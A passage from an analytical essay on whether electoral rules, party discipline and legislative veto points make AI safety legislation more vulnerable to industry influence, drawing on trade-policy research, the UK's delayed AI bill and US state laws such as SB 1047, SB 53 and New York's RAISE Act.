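Studies of tariffs mostly find the opposite. Rickard's *A Non-Tariff Protectionist Bias in Majoritarian Politics* reviews two of the main ones. Carolyn Evans compared 147 countries between 1981 and 2004 and found higher average tariffs under majoritarian rules. Sean Ehrlich studied 21 OECD countries between 1948 and 1994 and found tariffs 7.3% lower in the long run under proportional rules. But this difference was no longer robust once he controlled for the number of parties in government, the number of electoral districts and the strength of parties. On his account, proportional rules lower tariffs only to the extent that they produce disciplined parties and few districts, and a majoritarian country with disciplined parties might get much of the same benefit.

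In 2019 a group of researchers argued that the studies contradicted one another because they used only two groups. They turned Carey and Shugart's ranking into a scale from 0 to 12 and compared it with trade policy in up to 97 countries from 1990 to 2012, excluding countries once they joined the EU. They moved ordinary single-member plurality from the bottom of the ranking into the upper half because thousands of interviews by other researchers had suggested that some legislators felt much more pressure to win personal votes than Carey and Shugart supposed.

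With controls for income, land area, population density, unemployment, tariffs in the region and legal tradition, each step up the scale was associated with a rise of 0.029 in the logarithm of the average tariff. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a country ten steps further up the scale would have an average tariff about a third higher (e^0.29 ≈ 1.34), for example 8% instead of 6%. The standard error is 0.012, so the 95% interval for ten steps runs from about 6% higher to about 69% higher. The pattern was the same with two broader measures of protection, and the estimates held up under stricter definitions of democracy.

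Replacing the scale with a simple indicator for proportional rules, and leaving out mixed systems, gave an estimate of −0.090 with a standard error of 0.126. This is statistically insignificant and compatible with tariffs anywhere from 29% lower to 17% higher under proportional rules, so the indicator was too coarse to settle the question in this sample.

The figure of a third should be treated with caution for two reasons. The calculation treats every step in the ranking as the same size, which Carey and Shugart said the ranking does not justify. Electoral rules also rarely change, so the estimate comes from comparing countries, and some unmeasured difference between them could account for part of it. The researchers tried to correct for this by replacing each country's actual electoral system with one predicted from its history, and found larger effects.

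The scoring matters a good deal when comparing Britain and the United States. Carey and Shugart put them nine places apart. On the 2019 scale, single-member plurality scores 7 where parties endorse the candidates and 9 where they don't, which would put the two countries only two steps apart. At 0.029 a step, a nine-step gap would mean tariffs about 30% higher, and a two-step gap about 6%. André, Depauw and Martin found the same problem with government spending in *Electoral Rules and the Personal Vote*. They repeated an earlier study of 77 countries with several published classifications of electoral rules, and found that the choice of classification had important implications for the results.

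Subsidies are a closer parallel to an exemption in a safety law than tariffs are, because a government can aim a subsidy at particular firms, whereas a tariff protects every domestic producer of a good. Rickard measured the share of central government spending that went to grants, loans and subsidies for domestic industry in 68 democracies between 1990 and 2006. Governments in majoritarian systems devoted about 2.5 percentage points more of their budgets to subsidies when she classed as majoritarian any country with a legislative chamber elected by plurality. The gap was 1.7 points when she classified countries by how most lower-house seats were filled, and 1.5 when she also took account of mixed systems. These differences are sizeable, since governments in developed countries spend nearly 10% of their budgets on such support.

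Her results held without the EU countries, without the United States, and with party strength taken into account. She could not compare countries with themselves over time, because too few had changed their electoral systems. She also controlled for EU membership, and members spent about 3.4 points less than non-members. EU members face legal limits on subsidies and can be made to recover illegal ones. These outside rules, backed by penalties, seem to have restrained governments more than proportional elections did.

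Bagashka and Clark (2016), in *Electoral Rules and Legislative Particularism*, studied the bills sponsored by members of the lower houses of American state legislatures. Members sponsored more particularistic bills, meaning bills that help specific places within a district, if their districts had more seats or their parties held open primaries. Both results fit Carey and Shugart's argument that where voters choose the candidates, those with more rivals try harder to stand out. But Bagashka and Clark attribute these bills to legislators' ties to groups in those places, which they distinguish from the personal vote that members of Congress seek.

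Campos and Giovannoni (2017), in *Political institutions, lobbying and corruption*, studied companies instead of laws, using a 2005 survey of more than 8,000 firms in 26 post-communist countries. They counted trade association membership as lobbying, and about 37% of the firms were members. Firms were more likely to be members where districts were small, as Persson and Tabellini's reasoning would suggest, and where lists were open, as the personal vote would suggest. On open lists, larger districts should mean more rivals and more need for money, but firms in open-list countries lobbied less where districts were larger. Under closed lists, district size made almost no difference.

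Firms in these associations were 16% more likely to say they had influenced a law or regulation that affected them, while bribes made no reliable difference. Electoral rules seemed to affect firms' reported influence mainly by changing how many firms joined. These findings rely on what managers told interviewers, and managers who pay dues to an association may be inclined to think the dues achieve something. The data also cover only 26 sets of electoral rules, some of them in countries such as Belarus and Uzbekistan, where elections did not really decide who governed.

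Kselman's results go against the idea that personal votes make politicians easier to buy. In his cross-country comparison, rules that let voters choose among a party's candidates were associated with less corruption, and whether the system was majoritarian or proportional made little difference. Corruption is not the same as legal influence, and voters may punish a bribe more readily than an amendment that favors an industry. Still, his findings make it hard to treat a high personal-vote score as a sign of vulnerability to industry influence.

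### Does a safety exemption work like a tariff?

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether electoral rules affect AI law, or the regulation of technology companies in general. The trade studies apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy depends on AI companies sharing several features that steelworks and dairy farms plainly have.

The legislator for a steel town can take credit for the jobs that a steel tariff keeps there. An exemption from safety testing saves an AI developer money and time, but no particular town would notice the benefit. The leading American developers also have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so only a few of the 435 members of the House have one as a local employer. An industry with plants in a hundred districts can build a coalition of members who each want benefits for their own districts, but AI developers would have to persuade nearly all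 the members some other way.

This premise comes closest to holding in California, but the state's record doesn't fit the simple version of the theory. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the testing bill SB 1047, ran under his own name in a single-member district, and the state later adopted SB 53. If candidate-centred legislators always did what local employers wanted, such laws would be unlikely to start in California. The governor, who is elected statewide, vetoed SB 1047. Two bills are limited evidence, but under the district theory the resistance should have come from the legislature.

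AI companies also employ few voters. A US House district has roughly 760,000 residents, so a developer's 5,000 employees would be less than 1% of the population even if they all lived in one district. They could count for more in a primary with low turnout. A car plant of the same size also has suppliers, shops and pensioners around it who know that their livelihoods depend on it. AI companies do have a lot of money, and Rogowski and Kayser's argument is simplest when an industry offers only money. Politicians should then be harder to win over under majoritarian rules than under proportional ones, because they lose more seats when they annoy voters.

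That protection works only if voters are annoyed. In the example of the 600-seat parliament, the favour led to a loss of one percentage point of the vote. If nobody notices that a drafting change has exempted a class of models from a testing duty, no votes are lost, and tripling a loss of zero gives no protection. Trade policy has a similar weakness, since its technical detail makes favours easy to hide from the people who pay for them. A threshold for computing power is at least as obscure as a tariff schedule, and a company can ask for one set just above its own models.

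The personal-vote argument is also harder to apply outside the United States, where the leading developers are usually foreign. It explains protection for domestic producers, who have workers in the district, but a foreign developer may have a sales office in the capital and no workers anywhere else. Campos and Giovannoni found that foreign-owned firms were more likely to join trade associations and to say they had influenced laws. But they did not test whether foreign firms gained more where lists were open, so their findings are evidence that foreign firms can lobby, but not evidence on whether the personal vote helps them.

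A legislator with a personal following might even gain from being tough on a foreign company. Strict rules on an American model may earn a Polish or Irish member good headlines without threatening local jobs, unless local businesses complain that they depend on the model. Such treatment of a foreign company would count as protectionism in trade policy but would look like strong safety law in AI, although a law aimed at foreign models might be lax towards a weaker domestic one. High incentives for a personal vote could therefore be associated with stricter law in countries without a leading developer and laxer law in countries with one, and a study that averaged over both groups would find no effect.

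The analogy is also unclear about what counts as a favour to an industry. Tariffs favour an industry by adding regulation, because foreigners pay, while a favour on testing duties usually means less regulation. Rickard notes that some trade researchers think governments use product standards as a substitute for tariffs, and a 1995 study by Edward Mansfield and Marc Busch found that non-tariff barriers were higher under proportional rules, the opposite of the usual result for tariffs. A safety law resembles a product standard more than a tariff. Applying the trade literature to AI therefore requires choosing between findings that disagree.

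A politician can build a reputation by fighting an industry as well as by serving it. Carey and Shugart's ranking of electoral systems measures how much a personal reputation helps a candidate, whatever the candidate is known for. A legislator who doesn't need the party's permission can sponsor a testing bill that party leaders would rather avoid, and can weaken one for a donor. Strong incentives to seek a personal vote should make both more common, so a legislature whose members have those incentives might pass more AI bills with more exemptions.

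Of the theory's claims, the one about campaign money applies most easily to AI companies, because it doesn't depend on any voters working for them. Candidates who compete against members of their own party can't rely on the party's name, so they have to buy attention. In a system with primaries, a company can fund a legislator or a challenger from anywhere in the country. The effect depends on how much the law allows companies to spend, which varies widely among countries with similar ballot rules.

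### Data centres

Data-centre siting fits the trade evidence much better than model testing does. A data centre brings construction work and property taxes to people who live nearby, and a legislator who helped it get a grid connection can claim credit at the next election. A grant or a cheap loan to its builder is the kind of spending that Rickard counted. The people who benefit are largely the legislator's own voters, which is not the case when a legislator weakens a testing duty. That duty applies to a model wherever anyone trains or uses it, so a legislator cannot keep the benefit of an exemption inside the district.

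The drawbacks of a data centre are local too. Neighbours may object to the noise, the demand for water or the effect on electricity bills, and they vote in the same district as the people who want the jobs. The theory predicts that a legislator who depends on a personal vote will pay close attention to the site, but not which side the legislator will take. A strong personal vote could therefore lead to a subsidy in one district and a ban in the next.

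Companies could still influence safety law by bargaining over where they build data centres. A company might mention to a senator that it was considering a large site in the senator's state while the senator's committee was rewriting a testing bill. This would work only if the senator had real power over the bill and the company was willing to build elsewhere. The company that wants lighter testing would also have to be the one choosing the site, and many data centres belong to firms that only rent out computing power. This is a plausible way for the personal vote to affect AI safety legislation, but the trade studies did not look for this kind of bargaining.

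### How one might test it

A comparison of AI laws across countries could not yet replicate the 2019 study, because few democracies have binding rules on advanced AI and the 27 EU members share one AI Act, even though their ballots range from Spain's closed lists to Finland's open ones. A better test would compare legislators working on the same bill who won their seats under different electoral rules.

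All members of the European Parliament win their seats under proportional rules, but some countries use closed lists and others let voters choose among the candidates. A researcher could collect the amendments that members proposed to the AI Act, identify those that would have narrowed developers' duties, and compare members of the same political group elected under the two systems. Carey and Shugart suggested counting amendments as a rough measure of how much personal reputation matters, though they expected the work to be tedious. Legislatures such as New Zealand's, which elect some members from districts and others from party lists, would allow a similar comparison within a single country.

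If the personal vote makes legislators more useful to AI companies, members who compete with party colleagues for votes should propose more amendments that narrow the law. If they mainly want attention, they should also propose more amendments that tighten it, so a researcher would have to count both. The European comparison would also have to allow for other differences between members' countries, such as whether there is an AI company at home. With only one AI Act to study, a small difference would be hard to tell from chance.

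## Party discipline

A party with strong discipline can forbid its legislators to help a company, even when helping might win them personal votes. Whether this benefits the public depends on what policy the party announced and whether its own leaders follow it.

### Promises and penalties

*Party Discipline and Pork-Barrel Politics* (Grossman and Helpman, 2005) models how party discipline affects spending on local projects that benefit one district at the whole country's expense. In the model, two parties each try to win at least two of three equal-sized districts, and each district elects one legislator. The parties first announce how much they will spend in each district. Citizens then vote, knowing that politicians may break their promises but not how the other districts will vote. After the election, the winning party's legislators decide how much to spend in each district, and the three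 districts share the tax bill equally.

The legislators want to please their own districts, but their party punishes them for breaking its promises. If the party promised district *j* an amount *p*ⱼ and the legislators spend *g*ⱼ there, they incur a political penalty of (δ/2)Σ(*g*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)². The parameter δ measures discipline. At δ = 0 they can ignore the promises, and at a very high δ they carry them out exactly. A party will have a high δ if it funds local campaigns, assigns the good committee posts or chooses the candidates.

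The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose that spending *g* in a district gives its residents benefits worth 2√*g*. The last unit spent is then worth 1/√*g*, which equals its cost when *g* = 1. The efficient plan is therefore to spend 1 in each of the three districts. Each district gains 2 − 1 = 1, so total welfare is 3.

Now suppose one party wins two districts and has no discipline (δ = 0). Its legislators ignore the third district, whose residents pay a third of the taxes, so they count only 2/3 of the cost of each unit of spending. They spend until 1/√*g* = 2/3, which gives 2.25 in each of their own districts and nothing in the other. The benefits come to 6 and the cost to 4.5, so welfare falls to 1.5. The excluded district still pays 1.5 in tax.

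With δ = 1 and a promise of 1 to every district, the same legislators spend about 1.23 in each of their own districts, because the penalty for going further above the promise would outweigh the benefit. They also spend 0.33 in the excluded district, where each unit costs their voters 2/3 but reduces the penalty for falling short of the promise. Welfare is about 2.8, nearly the best possible.

Discipline looks purely beneficial here only because the example fixes the promise at 1. In the model, parties choose their promises, and they want to reward the districts that elect them and spend as little as possible on the others. The penalty makes this harder, because a generous promise forces legislators to spend something even in a district that voted for the other side. They will spend nothing there only if the promise is no higher than 2/(3δ), so at middling levels of discipline parties promise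 exactly that amount. As δ rises, the amount falls, and spending in the winning districts falls with it, from too much to too little. Once discipline is strong enough, parties are no longer willing to accept such low spending in the winning districts just to spend nothing in the excluded one, and promises rise again towards the efficient level.

Grossman and Helpman worked this out for a different benefit function, under which benefits stop growing at some level of spending. In the case they plot, the efficient amount is again 1 per district, and their formulas give these values:

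| Discipline (δ) | Promise to each district | Spending in each of two winning districts | Spending in the excluded district | A voter's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Extremely high | 1.56 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3.35 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A country with fairly strong parties can do worse than one whose parties have almost no discipline. Grossman and Helpman concluded that simple correlations between political institutions and policy can mislead. Comparing a country with a discipline level (δ) of 0.9 to one at 3.35 would suggest that discipline does harm, while comparing 3.35 to 10 would suggest the opposite.

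In their companion model of tariffs, *A Protectionist Bias in Majoritarian Politics*, stronger discipline moves policy steadily towards free trade. This result may be the better guide to AI, because an unjustified exemption from a safety law is like a tariff in that the right amount is zero, whereas some road spending is worthwhile. That is an analogy, though, and the spending model contains no companies or lobbying. Its parties write their promises to win votes. If a company helped write the promise, perfect discipline would deliver what the company wanted.

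### Do personal votes weaken parties?

Carey and Shugart's ranking of electoral systems suggests that a legislator with a personal following can risk defying the party. If so, candidate-centred elections would weaken discipline and let companies win over members one at a time. In *The personalization of electoral rules*, Däubler (2021) tested the link between ballots and party unity in Sweden, where local parties rank their candidates but a candidate with enough personal votes moves to the top of the list.

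Parliament lowered the share of the party's district vote that a candidate needed from 8% to 5%. Changing the constitution took two votes with an election between them, so legislators elected in September 2010 won their seats under the old rule but knew they would face the new one in 2014. The change mattered only on lists where, by the 2010 results, a lower-ranked candidate would have cleared 5%. Däubler compared 17 legislators on those lists with 95 on lists where the new rule changed nothing, allowing for how often each had rebelled before.

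Legislators who expected voters to matter more rebelled less. On bills their leaders supported, they voted no about half as often as the comparison group, which did so about 1.5 times per thousand votes. The 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to nearly 1.5 votes per thousand, and when Däubler also counted abstentions as rebellion, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

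Däubler's explanation is that the local activists who rank the candidates held more extreme views than the voters did. The government had lost its majority and needed compromises with the opposition, which moderate voters liked and activists disliked. Giving voters more power therefore pulled legislators towards their leaders. The result shows that personal votes need not weaken parties, but it doesn't show that they strengthen parties in general, because Däubler deliberately chose parties with this split. A legislator who depends on personal votes may have good reason to stay loyal on an AI safety bill that the leaders and most voters want, at least where campaigns are cheap enough that voters matter more than donors.

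### One target instead of hundreds

Discipline also affects which industries a government protects. *Institutional determinants of trade policy* (McGillivray and Smith, 1997) uses formal models to compare majoritarian countries. In Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, where parties are strong, the most protection goes to industries concentrated in marginal districts, which party leaders need to win. In the United States, where parties are weak, it goes to large industries spread over many districts, because many members then have a stake in protecting them.

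AI developers don't fit either description well, because they have few workers and those workers are in a handful of cities. Unless a developer is choosing a site for a data centre, it has to offer party leaders something other than local votes, such as technical knowledge, investment or money for the party.

The main objection to treating party discipline as a protection against industry is that it shields ordinary members but makes the leaders the only people worth lobbying.

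In a simple model, party discipline helps a company when its case is weak and hurts it when its case is strong. Suppose a legislature has 101 members, and the company has a 40% chance of persuading each one, independently of the rest. If members vote as they please, the chance that at least 51 agree is about 2%. If they all follow one leader, it is 40%. If the company's chance with each person is 60%, the figures are about 98% and 60%. Real legislators listen to one another and to the same lobbyists, so discipline would make less difference in practice.

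Leaders of a weak party who already side with the industry may also be unable to get their members to vote for what it wants. In 2025, for example, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal to restrain state AI laws.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

Britain is a useful test because its parties are disciplined and its governing party made a clear promise about AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won, said in February 2024 that the party would legally require AI companies to share their test results. The King's Speech in July, which set out the new government's programme, mentioned requirements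 for developers of the most powerful models, but neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what they would be.

The expected bill would have required companies to give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, as Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* describes. In early 2025 ministers delayed it until at least the summer. There was still no bill by December 2026, more than two years after the election and under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

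Many legislators wanted an AI bill. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Half of the committee's 12 members, including the chair, Alex Sobel, belonged to Labour, and the rest included three Conservatives. The committee's bill would cover much more than the manifesto promised, including deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, so it is only partly AI safety legislation. The next day, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses had asked Burnham to back Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass humans and escape their control. The government said a ban was not the right approach.

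Labour's discipline did not stop these members from speaking out, but they had no way to make the government keep its promise. Grossman and Helpman note that most political scientists use "party discipline" to mean leaders' power to make members follow the party's current line, while their own model concerns keeping members to what the party announced before the election. On AI, Labour's line departed from its election promise because the leaders themselves set the promise aside. In Britain, the government's leaders control most of Parliament's time, so they can do this by not introducing a bill. The model includes no penalty for doing so, because it assumes that leaders want their promises kept so that voters will believe the next ones.

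Burnham explained his position on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior MPs. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham set out four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of the technology for good. He wanted the G20 countries to agree on them during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office called on nations to come together urgently in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), when Burnham was asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first.

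### What the meeting records show

The British government's published lists of ministers' meetings show that the companies had easy access to ministers. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024. Baroness Jones, a minister, said it was unfair and unfounded to claim that the government listened only to big tech. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven American technology companies in the first three months of 2025, when the bill had just been delayed.

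According to the official list for those months from Kyle's department, DSIT (2025), he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind separately on 10 February. He discussed AI policy with Altman and Hassabis. His meeting with Amodei was about an agreement between Anthropic and the government, which Kyle signed three days later. On 21 March he met Anthropic again to discuss subjects that included AI regulation. His entries contain no mention of a bill or of any group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, although he met several groups that campaign on children's safety online.

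These descriptions are too short to show what anyone asked for. The entry for Anthropic's half-hour meeting in March, for example, does not show whether the company asked for a stricter law. A minister's written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), is similarly brief about six meetings with OpenAI in the first half of 2025, listing subjects such as support for businesses and AI in public services.

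The longest series comes from Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), which counted 42 AI-related lobbying meetings with British and Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. Some of that rise must reflect the general growth of interest in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the count includes meetings about data centres. But the true number is probably higher, because ministers don't have to report WhatsApp messages and advisers don't have to report meetings at all. Only press reports revealed 16 meetings between Keir Starmer's business adviser and large American technology companies.

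The records also can't test the theory's central claim, that companies in a disciplined system concentrate on leaders. The Westminster records cover ministers but not ordinary MPs, so even heavy lobbying of backbenchers would not appear in them.

### Other reasons for the delay

Labour sources have given conflicting accounts of the bill. One told The Guardian that there were "no hard proposals" for the legislation, while another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas 2024 but ministers held it back because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Computing reports both accounts. If the first source was right, there was no bill for the companies to stop, though they may have made ministers less eager to write one.

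American pressure is at least as good an explanation for the bill's delay as lobbying in London. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cites anonymous Labour sources who said that ministers had delayed it to please the Trump administration. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in Paris that February. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats were still reassuring Trump officials days before Burnham replaced Starmer, telling them that Burnham would not target American technology firms.

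Foreign pressure and lobbying are hard to separate, because companies can lobby the US government to put pressure on the British government. TechRepublic also cites a statement by Meta's global affairs chief that the company would take its complaints about European regulation directly to Trump. Joel Kaplan, who was taking over that job, had an introductory meeting with Kyle on 5 February 2025, at which they discussed British regulation, according to DSIT's list. Nothing in the list suggests that he threatened anybody, and he may not have needed to, because ministers who hoped for investment from American companies had their own reasons to avoid a quarrel.

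Ministers also disagreed with campaigners about what a law should do. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes legislators torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI already causes. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer, John Buyers, thought Narayan was overstating the law, because copyright owners can sue a developer but the law doesn't forbid training as such. Narayan's point about energy and data centres is stronger. If companies train the most powerful models abroad, a British law alone can regulate them only through the sale of their products in Britain. That is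 a respectable argument for seeking international agreement first, though it was just as true when Labour wrote its manifesto.

Other government actions in late 2026 suggest that the industry had not captured ministers. In September, Narayan (2026) told a parliamentary committee that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October he said that companies could not police themselves, and Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* that ministers were preparing new safety measures. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government that month also added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham admitted that the bill would not deal fully with the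 problems of AI, but a government that only wanted to please American developers would be unlikely to have sought that power.

The companies' own wishes had changed too. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he had spoken with the leading AI labs, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend. A sceptic could argue that global principles suit the companies better than a British statute, since they take longer to agree and may bind nobody. But Burnham also had a letter from the AI Security Institute, dated the day before he spoke, warning that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He might have said much the same if he had heard only from the institute.

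The evidence for capture is therefore weak. Companies had easy access to the people who decided, and opponents of regulation would have wanted the delay, but American pressure and the hope of investment could also have produced it. The institutional argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on why the leaders changed course. Once a few ministers preferred to wait, the MPs who wanted a bill could not bring one to a vote they had any chance of winning.

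To learn more, researchers would need the draft that Labour had reportedly finished by Christmas 2024, if it exists, and a record of what companies asked for in the weeks before and after. The government has set no timetable for a bill. Burnham hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but he has conceded that safeguards may have to start before then.

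## Veto points and the fight over state AI laws in the United States

In Britain, a few ministers could stop an AI bill by never introducing it. Nobody in Washington has that much control over legislation, but a bill there has to get past many veto points. These protect the status quo, so they help AI companies until a safety law passes and hinder them afterwards.

### Before and after a law passes

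The political scientist Ellen Immergut developed the idea of veto points in *Health Politics* (1992), which compares how Switzerland, France and Sweden made national health insurance policy. Doctors in all three countries worried that a state that paid for treatment would also control their fees. Swiss doctors resisted most successfully, though they weren't obviously better organised than the others. Swiss opponents of a law could force a referendum by collecting signatures, and the threat alone often made the government give way. Sweden's government could usually rely on its majority in parliament, so doctors there had no further chance to block a plan once ministers had agreed on it.

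George Tsebelis generalised the argument in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart. But counting them can mislead, because a player whose views lie between those of two others adds no new obstacle.

Suppose the strictness of a law runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10. The House prefers a law at 8, the Senate one at 5 and the president one at 2, and each accepts a bill only if it is closer to their own preference than the current law is. With no law in place, the president accepts anything below 4, so Congress can pass a law at 3.9. If a company persuades the president to prefer 0.5 before Congress acts, the president accepts only laws below 1. If the same effort persuades the president after the law has passed, the law stays at 3.9, because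 the House and the Senate both prefer it to anything weaker.

A federal bill needs a vote in a House committee, whose chair can decline to hold one. House leaders then decide whether it reaches the floor. The Senate has the same two steps, and most bills there also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Courts may later strike down the law. California and New York have much the same sequence without the 60-vote rule, but their governors are stronger than the rules suggest because legislatures hardly ever override vetoes. California's legislature last did so more than forty years ago.

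Congress has two common ways round these obstacles. It can put a measure in one of the budget bills that need only a simple majority in the Senate, or leaders can attach the measure to an unrelated bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

A bill must pass every stage of a legislature, so a company that wants no law has to stop it only once. If the company has a 30% chance of stopping a bill at each of five stages, it stops the bill 83% of the time. Across states the advantage is reversed, because the company has to stop the bill in every one. If ten states consider such a bill and the company stops each one 83% of the time, at least one state still passes it in about 84% of cases. This calculation treats the states as independent, but in reality they copy one another. Still, a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so one state's rule can change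 how it behaves across the country. This gives such a company good reason to want Congress to take the matter away from the states.

### What governors changed

SB 1047, the testing bill that Scott Wiener took through California's legislature in 2024, is the clearest example of a bill's text changing in line with a company's requests. In July, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers offering support if they amended the bill. In August, amendments in an Assembly committee removed a planned state agency, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and cut back the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all.

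The amendments reflect industry influence, since the request for them is dated and the bill's sponsor confirmed it. Whether this was capture depends on whether it harmed the public, and the amendments may have improved the bill's chances. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it.

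Newsom's stated reasons for the veto differed somewhat from the companies' arguments. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should handle the matter, whereas Newsom's veto message accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. The companies got the result they wanted, but his message isn't evidence that they persuaded him.

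A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, after a group of experts he had appointed recommended more transparency from developers. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not impose a general duty of care. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, welcomed the new law.

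New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used the threat of a veto to win changes to the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and she signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to amend it in 2026. Industry groups had wanted her either to veto the bill or to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments largely did the latter.

| Law | Forbids releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest civil penalty |
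|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, the legislature's text | Yes | 72 hours | $30 million |
| RAISE Act after Hochul's changes | No | 72 hours | $3 million |

The sponsors kept their shorter deadline and gained a new oversight office. When one of them, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress, a super PAC funded by the AI industry campaigned against him.

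The existing California law may have helped the companies in New York, because they could ask for terms that another large Democratic state had already accepted. It did not stop other states from going further. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of large developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California had dropped its audit requirement less than a year earlier. In California and New York, the companies had their best results with governors. That fits the veto-point argument, though governors also have their own reasons to worry about a state's economy.

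Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending rather than AI safety, is a test of whether veto points protect a law after it passes. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Business and technology groups wanted a delay and lighter duties. An attempt to rewrite the law failed in spring 2025, and a second attempt, at a special session that August, produced only a postponement to June 2026. In 2026, before the original duties took effect, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions affecting them.

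The veto points slowed the companies for two years but did not stop them. Tsebelis's theory can explain this if the law's start date is part of the status quo. Nobody had yet spent much on complying or used the rights the law would create, and each approaching deadline gave even the law's defenders a reason to negotiate. A law already in force would probably have been harder to undo. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info, reports that Colorado's law has become the test case for federal efforts in court.

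### Congress tries to override the states

Federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause. If the House were the only chamber of Congress, the clause would probably have become law.

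In the Senate, Ted Cruz led the effort and argued that state regulation would impede the market's growth. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Cruz offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but his compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, fell apart. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

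The 99–1 margin overstates how much senators disliked the idea. Once the compromise had failed, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and even Cruz voted for removal. The margin is also weak evidence about the effect of veto points, because a proposal that loses 99–1 would fail under almost any rules. The difference between the chambers is better evidence. The House had hardly discussed the clause, and the need for Senate approval gave opponents several weeks to organise against it.

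In November House leaders tried again, with Majority Leader Steve Scalise looking for a way to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. President Trump called for one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes. A coalition of technology companies also pushed for it, with the support of the White House's AI chief. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The attempt failed even though the industry and the president both supported it and their allies controlled Congress.

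Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both preemption defeats to the attempt to override the states without setting a meaningful federal standard. The resistance came from both parties. The leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, a Democrat from Illinois and a Republican from Montana, jointly declared their opposition (S&P Global, 2025).

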